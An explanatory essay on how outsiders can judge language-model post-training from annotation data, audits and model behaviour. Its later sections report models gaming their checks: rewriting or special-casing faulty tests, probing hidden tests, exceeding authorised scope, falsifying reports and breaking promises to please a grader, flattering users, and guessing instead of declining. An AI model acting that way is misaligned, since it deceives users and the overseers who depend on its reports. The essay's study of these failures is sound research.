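Suppose two annotators, A and B, read the same 100 pairs of answers about Bengali law and choose the better answer in each pair.

| | B chose the longer answer | B chose the shorter answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chose the longer answer | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A chose the shorter answer | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 pairs, which sounds good. But each of them chose the longer answer 80% of the time, and two people with that habit would often agree without reading anything. They would both choose the longer answer on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and the shorter one on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 0.68. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

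kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Agreement was weakest on the 20 pairs where A chose the shorter answer, since B agreed on only half of them. If both annotators had chosen the longer answer half the time, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. With only 100 pairs, the kappa estimate of 0.375 has a margin of error of about ±0.25.

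Kappa measures agreement, not accuracy, so two annotators who both prefer confident answers, right or wrong, could have a kappa near 1. A low kappa doesn't prove that the annotators were careless, either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose makers had previously released only combined labels. The weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of the disagreements by cause. A disagreement could have several causes, and the table shows the most common ones along with plain error.

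| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The two answers were 356 and 53 words long, and an annotator could reasonably prefer either. Some disagreements were about values, such as whether a model should refuse a question about physically disciplining a pet. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a paper on how training treats such differences, makes the same point about a survey of 1,500 people in 75 countries, whose preferences about AI answers depended on the person and the context. Sorting the disagreements by cause also involved judgement, and the researchers' agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6.

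Developers often settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote, which removes them from the reward model's training data. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on MultiPref's majority labels and tested it on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. On average, it still gave one of the two answers a 66% chance of being preferred.

An evaluator can check whether annotators disagree because of real differences or carelessness by showing them some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. If they repeat their own choices but still differ from one another, they probably have different preferences. If they often reverse their choices, many of their labels may have no preference behind them, a category that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes.

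### Expert re-labelling and check items

To measure accuracy, the evaluator can ask experts to relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels. If a panel of Bengali-speaking lawyers agrees with the annotators on 160 of 200 comparisons, the agreement rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Whether this is good depends on how often the lawyers agree with one another. If two lawyers agree only 85% of the time, the annotators do nearly as well as another lawyer would.

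The choice of expert matters too. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a test on 209 pairs in which specially trained annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 64% of pairs and annotators from the general public on 44%. Training may have improved the labels, or it may have taught annotators the same conventions that GPT-4 follows.

A cheaper check is to mix in items with known answers. For *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) paid 400 people to compare scientific abstracts. They hid an instruction to click the left button in two of the items and excluded 158 people who failed this check. Someone clicking at random would pass both items a quarter of the time. If all 158 were clicking at random, about 53 others probably did too and passed by luck.

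Attention checks catch annotators who aren't reading, but not those who read carefully and judge badly. Repeating items that experts have already answered is more informative, because it can also show an annotator's standards changing over time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for this problem.

### Released samples and an audited exam

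Developers seldom disclose enough for outsiders to judge human annotation. OpenAI, for example, scored zero on data labour. Orr (2026) writes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the methods behind labelled datasets remain largely undisclosed.

When a developer does release a sample of labels, outsiders can apply every measure above, but the developer has chosen the sample. The public version of HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 of the 12,000 pairs that annotators labelled, because its makers removed those with high disagreement. Anyone who used that version to calculate agreement would overestimate how often the annotators agreed. Released guidelines also help, especially for spotting instructions that would produce bad labels, but they don't show whether annotators followed them.

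Expert audits of public datasets give an idea of how hard annotation is. The most heavily audited is Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions written by specialists. Although these questions are used for testing, writing a hard question with a checkable answer is much the same job as writing a reinforcement learning task. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions had incorrect or misleading answers. It used human reviewers and AI to compare the answers with published literature.

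The exam's organisers responded with lower figures. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) puts expert disagreement with the answers at 15.4% overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if a single expert's dissent counts, so much of the gap between the organisers' figures and FutureHouse's may come from the definition of an error.

| Audit | Questions | Result |
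|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | About 29% incorrect or misleading |
| Phan and colleagues | Whole exam | Experts disagreed with 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18%, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 physics questions | 16% incorrect or unphysical |
| Zhai and colleagues | Whole exam | 27% verified, 46% revised, 28% uncertain |

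The physics figure is from *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of models' reasoning that had to check the questions first. The last row is from *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which a team at Alibaba tried to repair the exam. That row does not mean that 73% of the answers were wrong, because the team also revised questions that were ambiguous or left out an assumption, and labeled questions uncertain if it lacked the expertise to settle them.

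Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the repaired exam. Some of that gain may be an artifact of the repair process, since the team used models' answers to help find faulty questions and suggest repairs, though human experts made the final decisions. Alibaba also develops models that are tested on the exam.

One likely reason for so many errors is that reviewers did not have to check an answer fully if this would take more than about five minutes. Another is that the organisers favoured questions that leading models got wrong. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 5% of which have a wrong answer key, and that models correctly answer 80% of the sound questions but never match a wrong key. Keeping only the questions that models fail leaves 190 sound ones and all 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. A developer that selects training tasks because its model fails them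 should expect the same effect.

### Workers, suppliers and leaks

Annotators can describe how long they had per task, what the instructions said and whether anyone checked their work. But few talk to reporters, and those who do are self-selected. Smith (2025) reports in Fortune that Business Insider spoke to four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots. They said that users' unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar projects for other companies. The comparison is useful because the same people had worked for several clients. Four consistent accounts are good evidence that a problem exists, but very weak evidence of how common it is. Even if the four had been a random sample, their agreement would only show, at 95% confidence, that more than about 47% of workers would say the same. Confidentiality agreements and fear of losing work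 probably keep many satisfied and dissatisfied workers quiet, so it's hard to tell which way the sample is biased.

Job advertisements are easier to collect systematically. If a supplier repeatedly advertises for Bengali-speaking lawyers, some client is probably paying for legal annotation in Bengali. The pay and required qualifications give a rough idea of the standard the supplier wanted. But an advertisement doesn't show whom the supplier hired, and it rarely names the client, let alone the model. Suppliers also have an incentive to make their requirements sound impressive.

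Court filings may provide some evidence about annotation work. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists at least seven class actions against Mercor, a company that hires experts to produce training data. The plaintiffs allege that it collected, monitored and shared workers' data unlawfully. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, so it deserves less weight than sworn testimony or documents that emerge later. These suits also concern privacy and labour law, not the quality of the work. They could still incidentally reveal how the work was done, since the exposed data included screenshots of workers' computers, which might show how long people spent on each task.

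The lawsuits followed a cyberattack. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) adds that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that the attackers may have obtained developers' training methods. These reports are good evidence of who buys from Mercor, but they provide no evidence about the quality of its data.

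An earlier leak exposed working documents from Scale AI, another supplier. Business Insider found in June 2025 that the company had left training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in publicly accessible Google Docs. Like internal messages that come out in court, such documents are more credible than a system card. But Ticong (2025) notes in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* that strangers could edit some of them, so an evaluator would want to check a document's revision history before relying on it. The document might also be a draft, or apply to a project the developer abandoned. Leaks over-represent careless suppliers, and journalists tend to quote the most striking pages. Stolen files may also contain workers' personal information, so it seems better to rely on careful reporting about them than to download them.

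### What "delve" reveals about annotators

Some people have tried to infer from a model's writing who its annotators were. The best-known case is "delve", a word that ChatGPT overused and that spread through scientific writing. In PubMed, a database of biomedical research, "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. The journalist Alex Hern suggested that such words are more common in the English of annotators in African countries such as Nigeria. This would explain the overuse only if African English uses the word more than other varieties do, annotators prefer answers that contain it, and their choices taught the model to use it.

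Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched a collection of texts from many English-speaking countries for 21 words that ChatGPT overuses, and found that no variety of English used them especially often. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because most varieties had only about a million words of text. In PubMed abstracts from 2020, all forms of "delve" together appeared about once per million words. At that rate, a variety that used "delve" twice as often would contain about two instances instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance.

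Juzek and Ward then had 201 people in India compare abstracts with and without the overused words. Overall, the participants showed no significant preference. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they tended to choose the other abstract, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT.

Their 2025 study was larger and more careful. They had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 continue thousands of abstracts, and listed the words that the post-trained version used more. "Nuanced", for instance, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words. They then made 30 pairs of abstracts. The two abstracts in each pair covered the same subject, but one used many of the listed words and the other used few. The participants, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

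This result can easily be overstated. Juzek and Ward removed every abstract containing "delve" because the word had become notorious, so their experiment can't show whether anyone prefers it. The experiment also had no comparison group from Britain or the United States, so it can't show that dialect matters. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried readers from any country may treat certain words as a sign of quality. Participants chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase.

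The preference is also uncertain. It is significant (p < 0.01) in a simple test that treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, but people gave up to 20 ratings each, and all the ratings were of the same 30 pairs. The researchers' second analysis allows for this and gives an estimate of 0.524 with a standard error of about 0.016. The paper calls this highly significant, but its test compares 0.524 with zero, when no preference would be 0.5. The estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

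A model's favourite words may not come from human ratings. *The One-Word Census* (2026) tested which words models choose when they have a free choice, and followed open models through each stage of training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers matching the most popular choice among 105 models rose from 23% to 54% during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, though some of the rise came from the model learning to answer questions. The base model never chose "serendipity" when asked to pick a word, but the model began choosing it after supervised fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning data, "serendipity" was the word that an artificial random-word tool returned most often. An outsider who noticed the habit might have attributed it to annotators' preferences.

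A model's vocabulary is therefore almost no evidence of where its annotators live. A better test would have people in Nigeria, India and Britain rate the same pairs of responses, including some that contain "delve", with the same pay and time limits. The evaluator would also need the developer's records to learn who rated what. Even if the dialect theory were right, it would not mean that the annotators did poor work, unless their guidelines asked them to prefer another kind of English.

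### Flattery in preference data

The case that annotators reward flattery is stronger, because researchers have examined the preference data directly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues analysed public comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models. They described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or agreed more with the user, and used logistic regression to estimate each feature's effect on the annotator's choice with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of that choice. Annotators also favoured truthful answers, so a model trained on the data had to trade truthfulness against agreement when the user was wrong.

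Later work has narrowed this finding. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets, including the one from Anthropic, using a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate, as it would be if a user said that 7 × 8 is 56. An evaluator should therefore separate agreement with false or doubtful claims from other agreement, and report each dataset separately.

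Flattery can also appear without human annotators. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traced it through the training of OLMo 3 7B, which used preference pairs made by other models. The rate at which the model wrongly deferred to users more than doubled after preference training and stayed high through reinforcement learning. In half of the main preference data, the answer from a large model was labeled "better" and the answer from a small model "worse". Training on those pairs alone produced more flattery than training on pairs that a GPT model had judged. So when a commercial model flatters its users, as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 did, outsiders can't conclude that its annotators liked flattery.

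### When models label and experts write the rules

Preference pairs like OLMo's have no annotators, so an evaluator can't measure annotator agreement. *Olmo 3* (2025) treats preference training mainly as a way to teach ability by contrasting a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's, rather than to capture what people like. The evaluator should ask whether experts would also prefer the stronger model's answer and how else the two models differ, since training can pass on any consistent difference.

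If a model judges the answers, agreement between repeated runs is a misleading sign of accuracy. If five people each choose the better answer 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority vote will be right about 84% of the time. Five runs of a model that is also right 70% of the time, but repeats its mistakes, will agree perfectly and still be right only 70% of the time. It is therefore more important to compare the model's judgments with those of experts than with its own earlier runs. But if the developer names the model and publishes its instructions, an outsider can repeat the labelling exactly, which is impossible with human annotators who have since left.

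Experts increasingly matter because they write the rules that a program or model uses to grade answers. A single careless rating has little effect among thousands, but a faulty rule affects every attempt it grades. If a lawyer writes a rule that gives credit for citing a repealed section of Bengali tenancy law, the model being trained will earn that credit whenever it cites the section. An answer key so wrong that no attempt ever matches it does less damage, because all the attempts fail equally and a method like the K2 team's discards the group. Rules that give partial credit are riskier, because a bad one can still score some attempts above others and reward the wrong ones.

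An evaluator with access to the rules can have a second expert rank some answers without seeing the rule, then check whether the rule ranks them the same way. Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the exam, so rules that contradict several confident models are good ones to check first. To estimate how common faults are, the evaluator needs a random sample of rules instead. The sample size is the number of rules, not the number of attempts they graded. If the evaluator checks 50 rules and finds nothing wrong, up to about 6% of the rules could still be faulty.

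## Judging post-training from the model's behaviour

Developers keep their annotation rules and graders secret, but anyone who can query a model can observe the effects by counting how often it presents guesses as fact, cheats on tasks, flatters users or overuses a particular word. Finding the cause of a habit is harder, because a grader, a set of demonstrations or an instruction in the finished product could each produce it.

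An evaluator can pick a behaviour that post-training affects and measure it across several model versions and developers, using the same prompts and settings. They can then list everything else that could cause the behaviour, and look for a test that would give different results depending on which explanation is correct.

| Behaviour | Suspected cause | Main rival cause | Test that could separate them |
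|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing when ignorant | Graders gave no credit for declining | The model can't tell when it is ignorant | Announce a penalty for wrong answers and see whether guessing falls |
| Cheating on faulty tests | Graders that the model could exploit | Unclear instructions | Tell the model to stop and report any faulty test |
| Breaking the developer's published rules | Training that rewarded something else | Vague or conflicting rules | See whether people agree on what the rules require |
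| An odd word or phrase | A reward or demonstration that favoured it | The system prompt, or web text | Repeat the prompts without the system prompt, and on older models |

A system prompt, the standing instructions a product adds before the user's message, can create or hide habits in the model's behaviour. Evaluators should therefore use the developer's programming interface where possible, since it usually lets them leave out the product's prompt. Product filters, which can block an answer or pass the question to a different model, are harder to avoid. For example, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 with a "default fallback", which presumably means that a second model answered some of the questions. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

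### Guessing when ignorant

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of factual questions in six fields, including law and health. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, described the original set of 6,000 questions. The current version, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* puts its size at 3,000. The firm measures guessing by what it calls the hallucination rate:

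hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

The rates below are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
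| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

The hallucination rate covers only questions that a model failed to answer correctly, so a high rate doesn't always mean many errors. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly, so its 11% rate applies to the other 42% and amounts to about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly and had a net score (correct minus wrong) of 67, which implies about 12 wrong answers per 100 and a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. That rate is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's, but Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score because it answers so many questions correctly.

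Grading can teach a model to guess. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −*w* for a wrong answer. A model whose guess has a probability *p* of being right gains by guessing if:

p − w(1 − p) > 0

p > w / (1 + w)

| Grading rule | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 1 for correct, 0 for anything else | 0% |
| The K2 team's rule: 1 for correct, 0 for wrong, 0.25 for declining | 25% |
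| 1 for correct, −1 for wrong, 0 for declining | 50% |
| 1 for correct, −3 for wrong, 0 for declining | 75% |

Under the first rule, even a wild guess is a better strategy than saying "I don't know". A developer that trained a model on thousands of factual questions with this rule should expect it to almost never decline to answer.

Comparing versions of a model gives some evidence that post-training is responsible for its hallucination rate. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy hardly changed (56% and 55%, according to Artificial Analysis), so Google had changed how the model responds to questions it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar improvement from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, where the hallucination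 rate fell from 92% to 51% while accuracy rose by 4 points. That comparison is weaker evidence about post-training, because OpenAI describes Astra as the product of years of pre-training research.

A company's models may not keep a low rate of guessing from one release to the next. When the benchmark first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) credited Claude 4.1 Opus's first place to its low hallucination rate. A year later, Claude Opus 5.5 had the same rate as GPT-6 Astra.

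The exact figures also depend on the test and the effort level. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a rate of 15% for Argon on the older question set, compared with 4% on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, although the training is presumably the same. The gap between Google's models and OpenAI's is large enough to persist across tests and effort levels, but a five-point gap might not be. Leaked questions seem to be a smaller problem, since scores on the public and private questions correlate almost perfectly across 86 models.

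A developer's own figure may measure something different. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of the available model's performance. An evaluator can't compare either figure with the 51% above without knowing which questions OpenAI asked and what it divided by.

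An evaluator could repeat the questions after announcing a penalty of three points for each wrong answer. If GPT-6.2 Astra then declines most of the questions it had been getting wrong, it can evidently recognise when it is likely to be wrong, and its usual guessing is a habit that training could have rewarded. If it keeps guessing, it may be bad at recognising when it is likely to be wrong. Argon scored 5 points lower on accuracy than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the older set, so an evaluator could instead ask it for a best guess every time. This would show whether it has lost knowledge or become too cautious to answer.

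### Cheating when the tests are wrong

Suppose the grader for a programming task is a faulty test that no correct program can pass. In a group of eight attempts, seven honest ones score 0, and one that tampers with the test scores 1. The K2 team's formula gives the dishonest attempt an advantage of about 2.6 and each honest one about −0.4, so training on that group makes cheating more likely.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat on programming tests. The researchers altered the tests in two existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the written tasks. One version had a single wrong expected value, and the other had two tests that required different results from the same code. Models were told to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by cheating.

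GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks adapted from SWE-bench when one value in the tests was wrong, and on 54% when the tests conflicted. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it cheated on only 2.9%. Models rewrote tests, returned objects that counted as equal to anything, recorded how many times a test had called the program, or wrote exceptions for the exact values in the tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four methods, while more than 79% of cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted of rewriting tests. This difference may be because OpenAI's training environments prevented models from editing tests, so that only subtler methods earned a reward, but nobody outside the company can confirm this.

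How often models cheated depended heavily on their instructions. On conflicting versions of the short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest wording, which told it to pass all the tests, but 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flawed test. With the stricter wording, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. A model that passes a bad test after being told to pass all of them may have misjudged what the user wanted, so the 92% figure is poor evidence of an exploitable grader. Cheating despite a clear instruction to stop is much better evidence. Letting models hand the task back to a human also greatly reduced cheating by OpenAI's models (GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks) but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

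More capable models generally cheated more. They may have had more reinforcement learning with exploitable graders, or they may just be better at finding exploits. Comparing models from the same developer helps a little in telling these explanations apart. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7, which would be surprising if cheating depended only on ability.

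Newer models also differ widely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR recorded a higher cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. OpenAI later built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

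Together with the fall in guessing, this suggests that OpenAI changed its graders between the two models. But OpenAI could also have trained Astra on tasks much like its own test, which would lower the score without making graders harder to exploit elsewhere. OpenAI's announcement omits the number of trials behind the 0%. An outsider could test both models on newly altered tasks in the style of *ImpossibleBench*.

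### Departures from the developer's published rules

Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec. Both describe how the company wants its models to behave, so an evaluator can judge behaviour against the developer's stated aims rather than personal taste.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) automated the comparison. It split developers' rules into more than 100 statements, generated prompts to test each one, and used models to judge the answers. Across 16 models from six developers, it found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. For each model tested, one of the judges was a model from the same developer. This is a sensible minimum standard, because if a developer's own model finds that an answer breaks the rules, the developer can't easily blame the result on a judge biased against it. However, both models could still misinterpret the rule in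 the same way.

When a model breaks a rule, the rule itself may be flawed. Suppose a developer tells its model to respect adults' choices and to protect their wellbeing, and a user asks for help with a ten-day fast. Whatever the model does, someone can argue that it broke one of these rules. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) searched for such conflicts by generating scenarios that set one value against another and comparing the responses of twelve models. In scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, the five OpenAI models tested were 5 to 13 times as likely to all break the Model Spec as in other scenarios. If five models with different post-training all fail in the same place, the wording of the rule is a plausible cause.

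Before blaming training, an evaluator should show the rule and the model's answer to several people and see whether they agree that the answer breaks the rule. The evaluator should also use the rules that were in force when the developer trained the model, since both companies revise their documents. If people agree and the model breaks the rule in many differently worded prompts, then training probably failed to teach the rule or rewarded something that conflicts with it, but an outside evaluator can't tell which.

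### Odd words and their origins

An arbitrary habit can be more informative than a general one, because fewer things could have caused it. In transcripts that researchers published in 2025, the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 refers to an "OpenAI autop grader". An outsider might conclude that OpenAI has a grader of that name and that o3 learned about it in training.

The second half of that guess is better supported than the first. One of the researchers, who could examine checkpoints, found that the word was almost absent early in o3's capability training and became much more common as it went on. But o3 used the word loosely for many things connected with test set-ups, so the researcher was inclined to think it was the model's shorthand and not the name of a particular program. The transcripts are good evidence that o3 learned to think about graders, but they don't show which graders OpenAI used.

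The best-explained habit of this kind is the frequent mention of goblins by OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions rose further after GPT-5.4. OpenAI then noticed that the "Nerdy" personality, one of several that users could choose, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions. Nerdy responses therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many of these mentions as other responses.

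The model mentioned goblins and gremlins partly because the Nerdy system prompt told it to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. OpenAI found the other part of the explanation by comparing answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with goblins or gremlins above those without them. OpenAI gave that reward only in the Nerdy condition, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI then used some of the model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning in later training, which reinforced the habit.

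Outsiders noticed early that the models kept mentioning goblins, and were right that the habit was growing from version to version, but they were less successful at explaining it. *Why OpenAI's 'goblin' problem matters* records speculation that an instruction against naming such creatures was a defence against data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful text for a model to train on.

A careful outsider could have made some progress by selecting each ChatGPT personality in turn and counting how often it mentioned creatures. Comparing later versions, however, would have been misleading. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 never had it, but GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. Anyone who expected the habit to disappear along with its cause would have wrongly ruled out the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the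 problem, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of creatures.

The goblins also show how a system prompt can hide a trained habit. OpenAI told its coding agent, Codex, not to mention goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in Boing Boing's *ChatGPT goblin infestation explained*, 2026). Someone who tested Codex with that instruction in place would have underestimated the habit. But the instruction was a clue, since a developer has little reason to forbid something its model never does. OpenAI has published a command that removes the instruction, so users can compare Codex with and without it.

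### Flattery and the Claude character document

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. Many critics said the company had trained the model to win users' approval. Others pointed to the system prompt that users had recovered, which told ChatGPT to match the user's tone and "vibe".

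OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), largely supported the first group. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. It changed the system prompt as a quick fix, but had to withdraw the model to undo the training.

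The critics were right about the kind of incentive, but they could not have worked out the combination of rewards from ChatGPT's answers. The same behaviour would have fitted a guess that paid annotators had preferred flattery. Public preference data made that guess reasonable, but it would have been wrong about who was responsible. An instruction in the system prompt was also a plausible cause, and an outsider could have tested this by sending the same questions to the same version of the model with and without the instruction.

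Later that year, users recovered a long document from Claude Opus 4.5 that described the character and values Anthropic wanted the model to have. Other users obtained closely matching text, which would be unlikely if the model were inventing it each time. Sceptics had reasonably suspected invention, since models often make up plausible text about themselves. The document could still have been part of a hidden system prompt.

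In December, Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. She added that the recovered versions were not always completely accurate. Users who believed the document was genuine were right, but they could not assume that every sentence was Anthropic's wording. They also could not tell from the text how much the document had influenced Claude's behaviour, because a model can recite a description of good character and still depart from it.

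In all three cases, outsiders detected something real before the developer explained it. They were good at guessing the cause when a simple incentive or a long text pointed to one answer, but bad at it when the cause was an interaction between several rewards or rounds of training. Developers may be more willing to explain causes that are funny or already public, so outsiders' guesses are probably harder to check in most cases than in these three.

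### Growing deference to the grader

A model can also behave well for the wrong reason. Suppose a developer wants honesty and its grader rewards it. A model that aims to be honest and a model that aims to please the grader will give the same answers, so counting honest answers can't distinguish them. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the disposition to please the grader "reward-seeking". They define it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

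Telling a model what the grader wants is a poor test, because capable models notice they are being tested. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred. Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either, because models can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, and some developers have accidentally trained on what models write in their reasoning.

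Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks, that described what different parties prefer. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never described how AI models behave, so they gave the model no behaviour to imitate.

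The documents need to describe what a second party wants, because in early trials with only one party, models inferred that the others agreed with it. A model told only that the grader likes a certain coding style might adopt it to please users. If the documents also say that users want the opposite style, a wish to please users can't explain why the model adopts the grader's.

The researchers checked the method on three versions of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already favoured the grader.

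Further tests used checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish the work. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
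|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

By the late checkpoint, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. A similar pattern appeared in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, and in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks and four checkpoints, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so it hadn't simply become more responsive to every document.

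These results come from one run of one model, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. Training on the documents may also have had side effects. It made the early checkpoint break fewer promises whichever way the preferences ran, probably because the documents repeatedly mentioned honesty. The researchers also had to adjust the method many times before it worked reliably, so finding nothing in a new model would be weak evidence that the model doesn't seek reward.

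Exploitable graders are a plausible cause of the disposition. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with tests the models could tamper with, and both learned to edit the test files. When Højmark and colleagues applied their method to a choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points.

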